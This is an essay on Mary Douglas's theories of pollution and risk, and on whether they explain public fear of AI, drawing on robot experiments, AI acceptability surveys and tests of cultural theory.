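# Mary Douglas's Purity and Danger and Cultural Explanations of the Fear of AI

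## What did Mary Douglas say about dirt, danger and risk?

Mary Douglas (1921–2007) was a British anthropologist who studied how people decide what is unclean and what is dangerous. She did her fieldwork among the Lele, a people of what was then the Belgian Congo, and taught for many years at University College London. In *Purity and Danger* (1966), she argued that people treat as dirty or dangerous whatever disturbs the categories by which they order the world. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), written with the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, she argued that societies choose which of many dangers to fear, and that the choice supports a particular way of living together. Neither book is about artificial intelligence, but each suggests a reason people might fear it. *Purity and Danger* suggests that they might fear it because it blurs the line between human and machine, and *Risk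 and Culture* suggests that the fear might serve the groups that hold it. How far either explanation goes depends on details of Douglas's work that short summaries tend to leave out.

### Dirt as matter out of place

One of Douglas's first examples is a bathroom in an old house. Someone had made it by putting a door at each end of a corridor between two staircases, and had left the corridor's contents in place: an engraved portrait, books, gardening tools and a row of gumboots. The room was clean, and Douglas thought herself rather tolerant of disorder, but she could not relax there because things that made sense in a back corridor looked wrong in a bathroom.

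Douglas concludes that dirt is disorder. If we set aside what people have learned about germs since the nineteenth century, we are left with an older definition of dirt as matter out of place. This definition requires an ordered set of relations and a breach of that order. Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but they are dirty on the dining table, as food is on somebody's shirt. What people call dirty is therefore indirect evidence of how they sort the world. She uses "pollution" for the same idea on a larger scale, to mean whatever offends against a system of classification. People react to it by condemning "any object or idea likely to confuse or contradict cherished classifications." A taboo is a prohibition that people back with a belief that breaking it brings danger.

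No system of categories fits everything. Treacle, for example, is neither properly liquid nor properly solid. Douglas calls something an anomaly if it fits none of the available categories, or if it fits two that people want to keep separate. Someone who meets an anomaly can privately revise their own assumptions. Public categories are harder to revise, since each person accepts them partly because everyone else does. But people who ignore anomalies risk losing confidence in the whole system. Douglas lists five ways of dealing with anomalies.

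1. People settle on one interpretation. The Nuer of Sudan treat a monstrous birth as a baby hippopotamus, born to humans by accident, and lay it gently in the river where it belongs.
2. They get rid of the thing. Some West African peoples killed twins at birth, on the view that two humans could not come from one womb at the same time. A cock that crows at night gets its neck wrung, and no longer contradicts the definition of a cock as a bird that crows at dawn.
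3. They avoid it, and the rule of avoidance sharpens the category that the thing fails to fit.
4. They call it dangerous.
5. They use it in ritual, much as poets use ambiguity, to enrich meaning or to point to other levels of existence.

Douglas explains mainly in social terms why people call an anomaly dangerous. She grants that individuals sometimes feel anxious when they meet one, but she thinks it is a mistake to suppose that public beliefs grow directly out of private reactions. People who find that they disagree with their friends either waver or try to win them over, and calling a thing dangerous puts it beyond argument and helps to enforce conformity.

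### The pig and the pangolin

Her most famous anomaly is the pig. Leviticus, a biblical book of priestly law, allows the Israelites to eat land animals that have split hooves and chew the cud, and forbids by name several that meet only one of these conditions. The pig has split hooves but does not chew the cud. Earlier commentators had explained the ban as medicine, discipline or allegory; Philo of Alexandria thought Moses had banned the most delicious meats to curb gluttony. Douglas objected that such explanations deal with one animal at a time and that there is no end to them. She started from the command that accompanies the rules, "be holy," and read holiness as wholeness. In keeping with this reading, a priest must have no blemish, a farmer must not sow two kinds of seed in one field, and nobody may wear cloth made of two materials.

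On this reading, the Israelites' own herds set the pattern for a proper land animal. The only reason in Leviticus for avoiding the pig is that it doesn't fit this pattern; its scavenging isn't mentioned. The same principle applies to other creatures. Proper fish have fins and scales. Things that swarm or crawl don't move in a way that belongs to water, air or land, which is why a locust that hops is clean and one that crawls is not. Douglas predicted that the Israelites would have ruled penguins unclean if penguins had lived in the Near East.

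Richard Fardon's memoir *Margaret Mary Douglas* (2010) describes how Douglas became an Old Testament scholar in retirement and rejected most of her earlier reading of Leviticus in *Leviticus as Literature* (1999). She now argued that people were forbidden to eat the animals that fail the tests because those animals were objects of God's compassion. A scholar writing for the Biblical Archaeology Society, however, thinks her first interpretation is closer to the reality of ancient Israelite society, and points out that she never stopped stressing order. Her general account of dirt can survive without the Leviticus example. Her change of mind about the pig still matters because readers may first meet the theory through the original Leviticus chapter, which Hendel and Olyan, in *Beyond Purity and Danger*, call her best-known and most frequently anthologized essay.

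Douglas found the opposite case among the Lele, who revere the pangolin, an anomalous animal, rather than loathe it as the Israelites did the pig. The Lele sort animals into those of day and night, above and below, and water and land, and discriminating adults avoid animals that straddle these categories. The flying squirrel, not clearly a bird and not clearly an animal, is food for children and for very hungry men. The pangolin, or scaly anteater, fits the categories worst of all. It has scales like a fish but climbs trees. It looks like an egg-laying lizard but suckles its young, which it bears one at a time, like humans and unlike other small mammals. When a hunter comes, it curls into a ball and waits. Initiates of a special cult eat it in solemn ceremony, the village treats its corpse as a living chief, and everyone expects women to conceive and game to walk into the traps.

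Douglas suggests that the ritual works as a frame within which initiates can handle the monster without upsetting anyone's everyday categories, and can briefly see that those categories are man-made. She compares this to a gardener composting weeds. She had no Lele testimony to support this reading. When she asked about an animal they avoided, the Lele described its natural history, and when she asked why the pangolin should bring fertility, they said it was a mystery of the ancestors. She rests her case on the pattern, which in her view people can live by without being able to state it, just as speakers need not be able to state their grammar. That is a respectable way to study a culture, but it gives her little basis for predicting whether people will shun or revere a given anomaly. According to Fardon, she addressed this in 1972 by proposing that people who see themselves as a species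 apart, as the Israelites did, abhor mixing, while the Lele, who marry outside their own groups, do not. But half of that comparison rested on a view of Leviticus that she abandoned in 1999.

### What pollution beliefs do, and why they are not simply fear

Douglas says people use pollution beliefs to coerce one another and to express ideas about the social order. For example, if people believe that an adulterer's glance or touch makes his neighbors or children ill, everybody has a stake in his good behavior. As an example of the second use, Douglas reads beliefs that the sexes endanger each other through contact as pictures of society at large, though they may reveal little about how men and women actually get on. She thinks these beliefs represent hierarchy when only one sex is a danger to the other, and symmetry when the danger is mutual.

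The Coorgs, a small Hindu community in the mountains of southern India, are Douglas's fullest example of the expressive use. They treat the body like a besieged town, guarding every opening, and nothing that has left it may go back in. In one of their myths, a goddess beats her two brothers at every trial of strength or cunning, but loses her precedence forever when they trick her into taking the betel she is chewing out of her mouth and putting it back. Douglas connects this worry about the body's openings with the Coorgs' position as an isolated minority surrounded by a much larger caste society.

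Douglas thinks pollution beliefs express four kinds of social danger. The first is pressure on a group's outer boundary. The second is the crossing of lines inside the society, as with adultery, and the third lies in the uncertain margins along those lines. The fourth is a contradiction between basic rules, which she describes as a system at war with itself. A case from later in the book fits this description well. In seventeenth-century Spain, a high-born girl who took a lover risked dishonor and the lives of the men who had to avenge her, but her personal honor forbade her to refuse him.

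Douglas denies that any of this amounts to a theory of fear, a point that popular uses of the book often miss. She was arguing against nineteenth-century authors who thought people with "primitive" religions lived in terror, and she cites fieldworkers who found little of it. An Azande man who learns that he is bewitched feels hearty indignation, much as a European would on discovering an embezzler. She sees tidying and purifying as positive acts that try to make the surroundings fit an idea, with "nothing fearful or unreasoning" about them.

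Douglas concedes that recognizing an anomaly leads first to anxiety and then to suppression or avoidance. But a laboratory rat also shows disquiet when it finds its usual exit blocked, and Douglas thinks elaborate beliefs about pollution need a better explanation than that. Anyone who traces a modern fear to a blurred category is relying more on her concession than on her argument.

### Why dangers have to be selected

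Wildavsky sought Douglas out after reading an essay of hers on the environment, and the book they wrote together starts from the point that nobody can know more than a small fraction of the dangers around them. In *Pollution as Moral Coercion* (1982), an article from the same year, Wildavsky adds that the number of potential dangers is infinite, so people who tried to count them all would be left with no defense against any. People therefore have to choose which dangers to attend to, and something has to guide that choice.

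The Lele suffer from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites. Yet they single out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning as the dangers to worry about and act against, as the philosopher Ian Hacking reported in his review of Douglas and Wildavsky's book for The New York Review of Books. Douglas and Wildavsky do not call the Lele irrational, and they ask why the American list of the day, with nuclear power and industrial pollution near the top, should need any less explaining.

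Wildavsky infers that people pick the dangers that help them protect a way of life they already prefer. He finds it improbable that they simply worry about whatever is most dangerous, because people in the same country disagree so strongly and in such regular ways. Those who worry most about attack from abroad tend to worry less about pollution at home, and those who want strong measures against street crime are less concerned about income inequality. The inference is hasty, because people also disagree when the evidence is thin, and Hacking felt he had to point out that some pollution is real.

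### Grid, group and the four worldviews

To match fears with ways of life, the two authors used a classification from Douglas's *Natural Symbols* (1970), which she calls "a kind of necessary sequel" to *Purity and Danger* in *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*. The classification uses two measures. Group is how tightly a person is tied into a bounded group. Grid is how far fixed roles and rules imposed by others constrain what a person may do. Michael Thompson (1980), in *An Outline of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, separates the two by comparing a high-caste Hindu with a member of an egalitarian group. Both belong to a firmly bounded group, but the Hindu must also keep many rules that follow from his caste's rank among other castes, while the egalitarian has hardly any rank to maintain.

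High and low values on the two measures give four worldviews. The examples in the table come from *Cultural Theory*, a 1990 book by Thompson, Ellis and Wildavsky, as reported in Adams (2016), a handbook chapter also called *Risk and Culture*. The attitudes to danger come from Wildavsky's article.

| Worldview | Group | Grid | Example | Attitude to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | high | high | high-caste Hindu villager | Fears people who step out of their roles; trusts later generations to correct the faults of technology |
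| Egalitarian | high | low | member of a commune | Expects catastrophe from large technology and the large organizations behind it |
| Individualist | low | low | self-made manufacturer | Treats risk as opportunity; dislikes controls on exchange |
| Fatalist | low | high | non-unionized weaver | Accepts risk as luck or fate, since there is no alternative |

Thompson had a fifth type, the hermit who withdraws from other people's networks and groups altogether, but the standard version has four.

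Thompson draws on the older theory of dirt when he holds that ideas of pollution develop where people have boundaries to maintain, and so mainly where group is high. A high-caste Hindu takes great trouble to avoid rice on which an untouchable's shadow has fallen. The shadow does nothing to the rice, but the rule protects the social order. Hierarchists have many such boundaries to maintain, while egalitarians have only the one around the group. Individualists profit from removing boundaries, and Wildavsky even claims that a consistent libertarian recognizes no pollution, only costs for which nobody has yet found a market.

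### Center, border and sect

Most of *Risk and Culture* applies these ideas to the American environmental movement. Douglas and Wildavsky place the public and private institutions that hold power at the center, and voluntary groups that define themselves against the center at the border. People at the center expect the future to resemble the past, while people at the border are alarmed. A border group becomes a sect, in the book's sense, when its members are equals and a shared belief in a corrupt and threatening outside world holds them together.

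A group can campaign for nature without being a sect. The Sierra Club, an old conservation society, had grown fast under a vigorous leader, and its traditional members feared that growth would destroy its character. They won a vote, and the leader left and founded Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian. Douglas and Wildavsky thought the club had shown the typical worry of a hierarchy, that somebody would change its structure. The club went back to hikes and wilderness, while Friends of the Earth, their example of a sect, took up the fight against pollution.

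In the book's argument, a sect favors dangers that outsiders cause because it has trouble holding together. Members join and can leave by choice, and since they are equals, nobody has the authority to settle a quarrel. The Amish of Pennsylvania, another of the book's cases, choose their leaders by lot, and they split angrily when land ran out. The Hutterites, a hierarchical sect with similar Anabaptist roots, divide each community in an orderly way when it reaches 150 people. A group of equals can hold together if its members draw a sharp line between the good people inside and the predatory people outside, and dangers that outsiders cause help keep that line sharp.

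The size of the danger also matters. Wildavsky reasons that people can repair a broken machine or replace a faulty technology, so a modest or reversible harm calls only for adjustments that don't fundamentally change the center. A threat to life itself cannot be met with adjustments and calls for the radical change the sect already wanted. Delay also helps the sect's case, because a harm that has not arrived may still be coming. Sect members need to agree on an image of cosmic evil, and Douglas and Wildavsky write that "the idea of global, irreversible damage serves well" for this purpose.

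Each step in the argument is plausible on its own, but the steps rest on a few cases, and Douglas's co-author, Aaron Wildavsky, had strong feelings about the people in them. Fardon quotes a letter Douglas wrote to Thompson in 1980, while the book was in progress: "Environmental groups are to Aaron what red rags are to a bull." She worried that he attacked these groups before telling them apart.

The 1982 book describes three positions, while later work has four. When the book came out, Kirkus Reviews summarized the three as hierarchists and market individualists, both at the center, and the sectarian border that criticizes them. The book leaves out fatalists, presumably because people who see no point in acting do not campaign. Wildavsky already had the fourth position, since his article of that spring includes a four-cell table with "despotic fatalism" in one corner. The use of all four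 as a general map, under the name Cultural Theory, came later. In The American Interest in 2007, Douglas credited that use to Thompson and Wildavsky jointly, while reminding readers that the original idea was hers.

The two versions support different claims. The three-part scheme of 1982 is mainly about organizations, and it predicts what a small group of equals will campaign against. The four-part scheme pairs each social setting with a type of person and a set of preconceptions about the world. Researchers can test these pairings by survey, and several later did.

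## Do people fear AI because it blurs the line between human and machine?

In Douglas's terms, a chatbot is an anomaly because it is part person and part thing. It gives advice, carries on a conversation and apologizes for its mistakes, which only people did until recently. The UK's AI Security Institute noted that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, seemed willing to laugh, tease and flirt in spoken demonstrations. But a chatbot is also a product that a company can copy, sell and switch off. If Douglas's account applies, we would expect people to feel averse to chatbots and try to forbid them or keep them separate. This reading can be called boundary anxiety, though Douglas never used the term.

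Research can test several predictions of the claim that people fear AI because it blurs the line between human and machine. Aversion should grow as machines take on more human traits, and the reason should be that people feel the line becoming less clear, rather than that the machines are unfamiliar or powerful. People who draw the line most firmly should be the most averse. Douglas also thought that people call anomalies dangerous, so people should see the most danger in the machines that blur the line most.

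### Monsters and minds out of place

The Dutch philosopher Martijntje Smits built a theory of technology on Douglas's work. In *Taming monsters*, Smits (2006) argues that public discomfort with a new technology centers on the complaint that it is unnatural. Experts often suppose that better information about risks will cure this discomfort, but she finds that it mostly fails to do so and often divides people further. In her alternative, monster theory, a technology looks monstrous when it mixes things that a culture keeps separate. People respond in one of four styles: they exorcise the monster, embrace it, adapt it to their existing categories, or assimilate it by changing both the technology and the categories.

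Smits was not writing about today's AI, so the following matches are inferences from her theory.

- **Exorcism.** Some Americans say they would reject AI-generated art even if it did only good. Nothing short of removing it would satisfy them.
- **Embrace.** Uber drivers sometimes feel "blessed by the algorithm" when the platform sends them a good customer, according to Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of AI. They treat an opaque machine as something like a god.
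- **Adaptation.** A designer can give a household robot a body that nobody could mistake for a human one, as with the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The robot then stays among the machines.
- **Assimilation.** People are working out new manners. In an American survey by Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, thanking an AI assistant scored 6.01 for acceptability on a scale from 1 to 7. Shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing scored 5.24. These respondents seem to have made room for a third kind of thing, which deserves courtesy but has no right to exist.

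The four styles classify responses well enough after the fact, but they don't help much to predict which style a given group will adopt. Douglas had the same problem with the pig and the pangolin.

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson studied robot makers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *An Anthropology of Robots and AI* (2015), she uses the phrase "annihilation anxiety" for the fear of human destruction that surrounds robots, and traces how robots changed from workers in the 1920s to companions in the 2000s. She examines how fiction and laboratory work shape each other, and her argument does not depend on Douglas. A reader could connect it to Douglas by arguing that a robot companion blurs the line between human and machine more than a robot worker does. But fiction is poor evidence for this, because it tends to combine the fear of a blurred line with the fear of destruction.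 In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that gave robots their name, the robots look like people and also wipe people out.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist of AI and religion, adapts Douglas's "matter out of place" into "mind out of place" and proposes that people become anxious when they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. In her wider method, the anthropology of anxiety, she collects incidents of fear, describes the forms they take and looks for the cultural influences on them. Her sources for this include Douglas, Freud on the uncanny, and Victor Turner on liminality, the in-between stage of a ritual.

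One incident Singler discusses is the Twitter reaction to a 2018 video in which Atlas, a humanoid robot, leaps over obstacles. Another is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member of the online forum LessWrong posted in 2010. It imagines a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it. The forum's founder banned the topic and said the post had psychologically harmed some readers.

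It is hard to tell from these cases whether people were frightened because a mind seemed out of place. One person who watched Atlas wondered how long it could chase you before it ran out of power, and the Basilisk threatens eternal torment. People can fear being chased or tortured without caring about categories. Singler also attended a conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Speakers there looked forward to descendants who might not be recognizably human, though this blurring should have repelled them if the explanation were right.

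### Experiments with robots

Social psychologists have tested an idea close to the boundary reading, though they started from research on human groups. Group members like their group to be distinct and resent outsiders who could pass for members. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) asked whether people feel the same way about robots.

In their first study, 182 people each saw photographs of one robot, which was either plainly mechanical, a humanoid with a head and limbs but visible machinery, or an android that closely copied a human body. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements about the damage the robot might do, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements included "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence" and "I think the robot will soon control humans." Average scores rose from 2.19 for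 the mechanical robots to 2.62 for the humanoids and 3.23 for the androids. Statistically, the rise was explained by how human the robot looked, not by how much feeling people attributed to it. In a second study, 51 psychology students rated all three types. They thought androids did most to undermine the distinction between humans and machines, and this perception accounted for the greater damage they expected from androids.

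The scores rise in the order that the boundary reading requires, but they are low. Even androids scored below 4, which meant "neither agree nor disagree," so participants on average disagreed that androids would do damage. The scale also combines a worry about human worth with a worry about control, and only the worry about human worth is clearly about the boundary between human and machine.

*I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work in three studies of 55, 60 and 67 people, mostly women of about nineteen. Participants expected more damage from more human-looking robots, and in each study the sense of a blurred line accounted for this difference. In the second and third studies, participants also judged whether the robots could think or feel, which matters more for AI than appearance does, since most AI has no body. The results were inconsistent. The degree to which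 participants attributed a mind to the robots helped to account for the blurred line in one of six comparisons in the second study and three of six in the third.

Müller and colleagues suggest that people looking at photographs may have been unable to imagine that the robots had minds. That seems likely. They cite an earlier experiment by Stein and Ohler that avoided this problem. Its participants watched two digital characters have an emotional exchange, and found it eeriest when they believed the characters were autonomous AIs. This supports Singler's "mind out of place" better than any of the responses to photographs do, although the autonomous characters may also have been eerie because they seemed less predictable.

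Related research concerns the uncanny valley, the drop in liking that people report for robots that look almost human. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed it in 1970. One old explanation is that such robots are hard to classify, and that this difficulty is unpleasant. *Uncanny but not confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation with the faces of 122 real robots and 60 humans, and 358 participants at six colleges and universities in four countries. In sessions about a week apart, participants rated how human each face looked, from −100 to +100, and how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with. They also sorted the faces into "robot" and "human" as fast as they could, while software tracked whether the cursor wavered between the two buttons, a sign of confusion.

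Participants showed an uncanny valley, but the faces they disliked most were easy to classify, which counts against confusion as the explanation. Dislike peaked at about −24 on the human-likeness scale, where participants almost always sorted the faces as robots. They were evenly split on whether faces were robot or human at about +43, and on average they did not dislike the faces there. Confusion accounted for roughly 7 percent of the effect of human likeness on liking, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

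This result makes it hard to maintain that people dislike androids because they can't tell what the androids are. It does less damage to Douglas's theory, since she counted the pig as an anomaly even though no Israelite needed to wonder whether it was a pig. Mathur and colleagues think a promising alternative is a mismatch between features, such as mechanical eyes in an otherwise human face, which is close to what Douglas meant by an anomaly. But if a face can be an anomaly without confusing anybody, researchers need some other way to identify anomalies beforehand. Otherwise they can call any robot an anomaly once people turn out to dislike it.

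Ferrari and colleagues report a survey of Americans by MacDorman and Entezari, in which people who saw robots and humans as mutually exclusive categories found androids eerier than others did. This is a correlation, but Douglas's theory would lead us to expect it, while a theory based only on ugly faces would not.

### Unnatural uses and dangerous uses

The most useful evidence on AI in general comes from the survey of 589 Americans by Eriksson and colleagues, which covered 100 uses of AI, from drafting office emails to launching nuclear weapons. For each of twelve uses, participants marked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and then rated how acceptable the use was. Together the five qualities predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability across uses, compared with 69.6 percent for risk and benefit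 alone.

Those figures describe averages, and individuals are much less predictable. People may also tick "unnatural" just because they disapprove, so the researchers recalculated each quality, giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities still predicted 46.6 percent. Unnaturalness counted against a use in every domain examined, and 97 percent of those who rated a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural. Smits was right, at least for AI, that people's sense of the unnatural deserves attention alongside their estimates of risk.

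The same survey gives less support to the other half of Douglas's account, that people call anomalies dangerous. If they do, the uses they find unnatural should also be the ones they find risky, but across the 100 uses the correlation between the two was only 0.18. Risk correlated much more strongly with reduced accountability, at 0.49. This is not a decisive test, because a participant might tick "unnatural" for reasons other than a use crossing the line between human and machine. Still, it suggests that a blurred boundary helps to explain why people disapprove of some uses of AI but does little to explain which uses they think dangerous.

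Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was the use participants found least acceptable. Ninety-four percent called it risky and 62 percent called it unnatural. People can object to this use without thinking that a launch system resembles a person.

The wider claim that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe also doesn't depend on AI resembling humans. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) draws on the orthogonality thesis, a philosophical argument that an artificial agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. If that is correct, greater intelligence alone does not make a system safe. The argument applies to a system with no face, voice or apparent feelings as much as to an android. Someone could accept it and feel at ease with androids, or loathe androids and think the catastrophe far-fetched, so experiments on how people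 feel about androids provide very little evidence about their concern over a catastrophe.

### A taboo or a firm principle?

Some opposition to AI does not seem to rest on danger. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, examined this opposition. It first analyzed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was about as common in headlines on AI as in those on vaccines and genetically modified organisms. The sharpest rise came within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. This fits the boundary reading, because ChatGPT introduced the general public to a machine that could hold a conversation. It also fits most other explanations, because the same machine could do people's homework and threaten their jobs.

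The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications. Outright opponents were a minority, between 6 and 44 percent depending on the application. Most of them showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they still objected when asked to assume that the application was safe and beneficial. Most also thought that even a small amount was wrong, and that it would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of the preprint reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four applications it covered: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI. The researchers also invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. A moralization score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42 percent less use of AI.

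This does not quite fit Douglas's sense of taboo, which includes a belief in danger, because these opponents say they would keep the prohibition even if the danger were gone. Anyone with a firm moral conviction would answer the same way. A person who opposes slavery, for example, doesn't reconsider on learning that it was profitable. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) likewise found that people often reason from rules when they judge a use of AI unacceptable, and this is an ordinary way to think about right and wrong. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that a rule-based objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is.

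Opponents typically gave practical reasons when they explained themselves, which also makes the taboo reading more plausible. They held a rule regardless of consequences but warned others of the consequences, which fits Douglas's view that danger is used to enforce rules. However, a person with a considered principle might do the same, choosing the reasons most likely to persuade. Some respondents may also have found it hard to believe in a harmless AI and answered with real AI in mind.

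If people oppose AI because of a taboo about the line between human and machine, they should object most to the applications that cross it most openly. The survey gives little sign of this. A romantic companion imitates a person far more openly than a legal tool does. Yet a single general attitude best accounted for people's answers across all the applications, so those who objected to one tended to object to the rest. Distrust of the companies that make AI could produce the same pattern. The preprint makes a good case that some opposition to AI is moral, but it doesn't show that people are defending the line between human and machine.

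### Slop, and anomalies that nobody minds

People now use "slop", an old word for kitchen waste and pig feed, for unrequested AI-generated text and images that arrive in bulk. This is clearly pollution language, though applying Douglas to it is again an inference. A generated picture bothers few people when a friend shares it as an experiment, but the same picture looks like slop in a feed where people expect photographs or an artist's own work. In that feed, it would be what Douglas calls matter out of place.

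A simpler explanation is that people object to slop because it is bad and there is too much of it. They complain about spam written by humans for the same reasons. The two explanations differ over AI work that is good and scarce. If only quality and quantity matter, nobody should object to it. The moralization study offers some evidence on this. Most opponents of AI-generated art disregarded its risks and benefits, and most opponents of AI in general said that the amount made no difference. They seem to object to where the work came from. Many other people who say "slop" probably just mean that the work is bad.

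A more general problem for the boundary reading is that much matter out of place does not feel like dirt. People feel no disgust at a library book on the wrong shelf or a glove on a railing. Douglas allowed for anomalies that people revere, like the pangolin, but people hardly react to the book or the glove. Being out of place may therefore be necessary for something to count as dirt, but it cannot be sufficient.

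Cearns describes a Buddhist memorial service in Japan for over a hundred robotic pet dogs designed to give a sense of life. A priest chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort their spirits and free them from their mechanical bodies. A machine with a spirit blurs a line as much as anything in the laboratory studies, yet the mourners responded with affection and some amusement. In a milder example, 46 percent of the Americans who rated apologizing to an AI system called it unnatural, but the average acceptability rating for apologizing was 5.25 out of 7.

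The boundary reading therefore needs a further condition to explain why some misfits offend people and others don't. One candidate is unfamiliarity. *Uncanny sociocultural categories* (Schoenherr and Burleigh, 2015) connects the uncanny valley with the animals that Douglas's Lele avoided, but traces the aversion to how rarely people meet such things. If this is right, the aversion should fade with exposure. Consistent with this, Eriksson and colleagues found that people with experience of a particular use of AI were less likely to call it unnatural and more likely to accept it, with a typical correlation of 0.34 between experience and acceptance for personal uses. However, people also avoid uses they already dislike, and one survey cannot separate the two explanations. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, boundary anxiety about AI may be a temporary reaction to something new.

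Douglas's own explanation was social, which implies that people's reactions to AI should depend on whether they need the line between human and machine to stay firm. An illustrator whose living depends on that line has a reason to defend it that a student looking at photographs of robots lacks. None of the studies described here measured what participants stood to lose.

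## Do people's social values decide which AI risks they fear?

If Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk is right, a person's views on how to run a society should predict which AI risks worry them. AI is a good test case because people attribute many different dangers to it, from biased hiring software to human extinction.

### Predictions for AI

Douglas and Wildavsky made no predictions about AI, but later researchers made specific ones about other technologies. In *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) set out what each worldview should lead people to fear, then tested this on people in Norfolk, England. The right-hand column of the table is an inference that extends their account to AI.

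| Worldview | Expected fears, according to Marris and colleagues | Inference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Threats to social order, such as crime; little concern about technologies that experts manage | AI that escapes the control of the proper authorities; few objections to police or military AI |
| Egalitarian | Secretive, concentrated power; irreversible catastrophes, especially unfair ones | Biased algorithms, the power of AI companies, extinction |
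| Individualist | Interference with free bargaining, such as government regulation of business | Overregulation of AI |
| Fatalist | Nothing in particular, since events depend on chance | No particular AI risk, since worrying changes nothing |

Fear of extinction is a poor test of the theory, because two of the four worldviews could lead to it. An egalitarian should fear an irreversible catastrophe caused by large companies, and a hierarchist should fear a machine that nobody can command, since it represents a complete breakdown of authority. We therefore learn little about someone's worldview from finding that they fear extinction. The predictions about bias, policing and regulation are more useful, because they differ between worldviews.

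### How well worldviews predict fears

Most survey tests use some version of a questionnaire by Karl Dake, who wrote his dissertation under Wildavsky. People say how far they agree with statements such as "Cooperating with others rarely works," which Dake took as a sign of fatalism, and then rate a list of risks. Researchers use the answers to score each person's worldview, then calculate what percentage of the variation in risk ratings those scores explain, from zero if they don't help predict the ratings to 100 if they predict every rating exactly.

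In the main British sample, 131 residents of Norwich rated thirteen risks in interviews of about an hour. Eighteen of the 25 predictions came true. For example, people with higher egalitarian scores worried more about nuclear power and the ozone layer, and people with higher hierarchist scores worried more about mugging and terrorism. But Marris and colleagues measured risk in five ways and counted a prediction as correct if any one of them supported it, which made it easier for predictions to succeed.

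The links were also weak. Worldviews explained at most 14 percent of the variation in how people rated a risk. Judgments about the risks, such as how much dread they inspire and whether they threaten future generations, explained up to 50 percent. That comparison is a little unfair to the cultural theory, because dreading nuclear power is nearly the same as considering it risky.

A larger French study, *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998), produced an even lower figure from interviews with a representative sample of 1,022 people about twenty risks. Worldviews explained 6.3 percent of the variation for terrorism, the highest figure for any risk, and less than 4 percent for sixteen of the twenty. Standard characteristics such as sex, age and class explained slightly more, up to 7.8 percent. Egalitarians worried more about industrial risks and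 hierarchists about crime and terrorism, as the theory predicts, but individualism predicted almost nothing.

Brenot and colleagues reasonably say that they tested Dake's questionnaire, and that its failure need not count against the theory. French people who scored high on hierarchy also tended to score high on individualism (a correlation of 0.49), although the theory treats these as separate ways of life. In Norwich, only 14 percent of people scored above the midpoint on exactly one worldview. A better questionnaire might sort people more cleanly. But perhaps most people hold a mixture of worldviews, in which case the theory will be a poor guide to individuals whatever questionnaire is used.

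In the Norwich results, individualists rated car driving as a low risk and egalitarians rated it as a high one, apparently because individualists were thinking of crashes and egalitarians of exhaust fumes and new roads. Surveys of opinion on AI may be even harder to interpret, because "AI" is a much vaguer term than "car driving" and two people who rate its risks may be thinking of very different things.

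### Kahan's alternative

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks better measures can rescue the theory. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, he objects that Dake's scales allow one person to be both a strong hierarchist and a strong egalitarian, so that the theory makes no definite prediction about what that person will fear. Kahan instead uses one scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism, which corresponds to grid, and another from individualism to communitarianism, which corresponds to group. Each person therefore has a single position on each scale.

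Kahan drops fatalists from this map. He admits that he never understood why high grid and low group should produce fatalism, and he puts the hierarchical individualist in that corner instead. His example is the Marlboro Man, a rancher who resents outside interference but expects his family and ranch hands to keep to their roles.

Kahan also offers an explanation of how a group's needs could cause an individual to believe something, which Douglas and Wildavsky leave unclear. In his account, people depend on their group for status and self-esteem, so they unconsciously adopt the beliefs that keep them in good standing, and they give more credit to evidence that favors those beliefs. He calls this cultural cognition.

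His most relevant experiment concerned nanotechnology, at a time when about 80 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. He and his colleagues gave balanced information to some of their 1,850 participants and none to the others. Among those given no information, an estimated 61 percent of hierarchical individualists thought nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks, and the estimate for egalitarian communitarians was the same. Among those given information, the estimates were 86 percent for hierarchical individualists and 23 percent for egalitarian communitarians.

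Kahan reports that worldviews predict Americans' views on several disputed risks better than education, income or political ideology do. Some of this success may come from how he worded his questions. One item on the individualism scale states that government regulations are a waste of time and money, and anyone who agrees has an obvious reason to doubt risks that would call for more regulation. The scales may also work less well outside the United States, as Douglas told him that they had an American feel.

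Other followers of Douglas reject surveys of individuals. Thompson and the anthropologist Steve Rayner have argued that worldviews belong to institutions, so a person may think like a hierarchist at work and like an egalitarian at home. Kahan replies that this could not explain why the same people keep disagreeing about nuclear power or the climate wherever they are. He suggests moving people between institutions at random to see whether their fears change. This experiment would settle the matter, but it would be very hard to run in a real institution such as a nuclear power plant.

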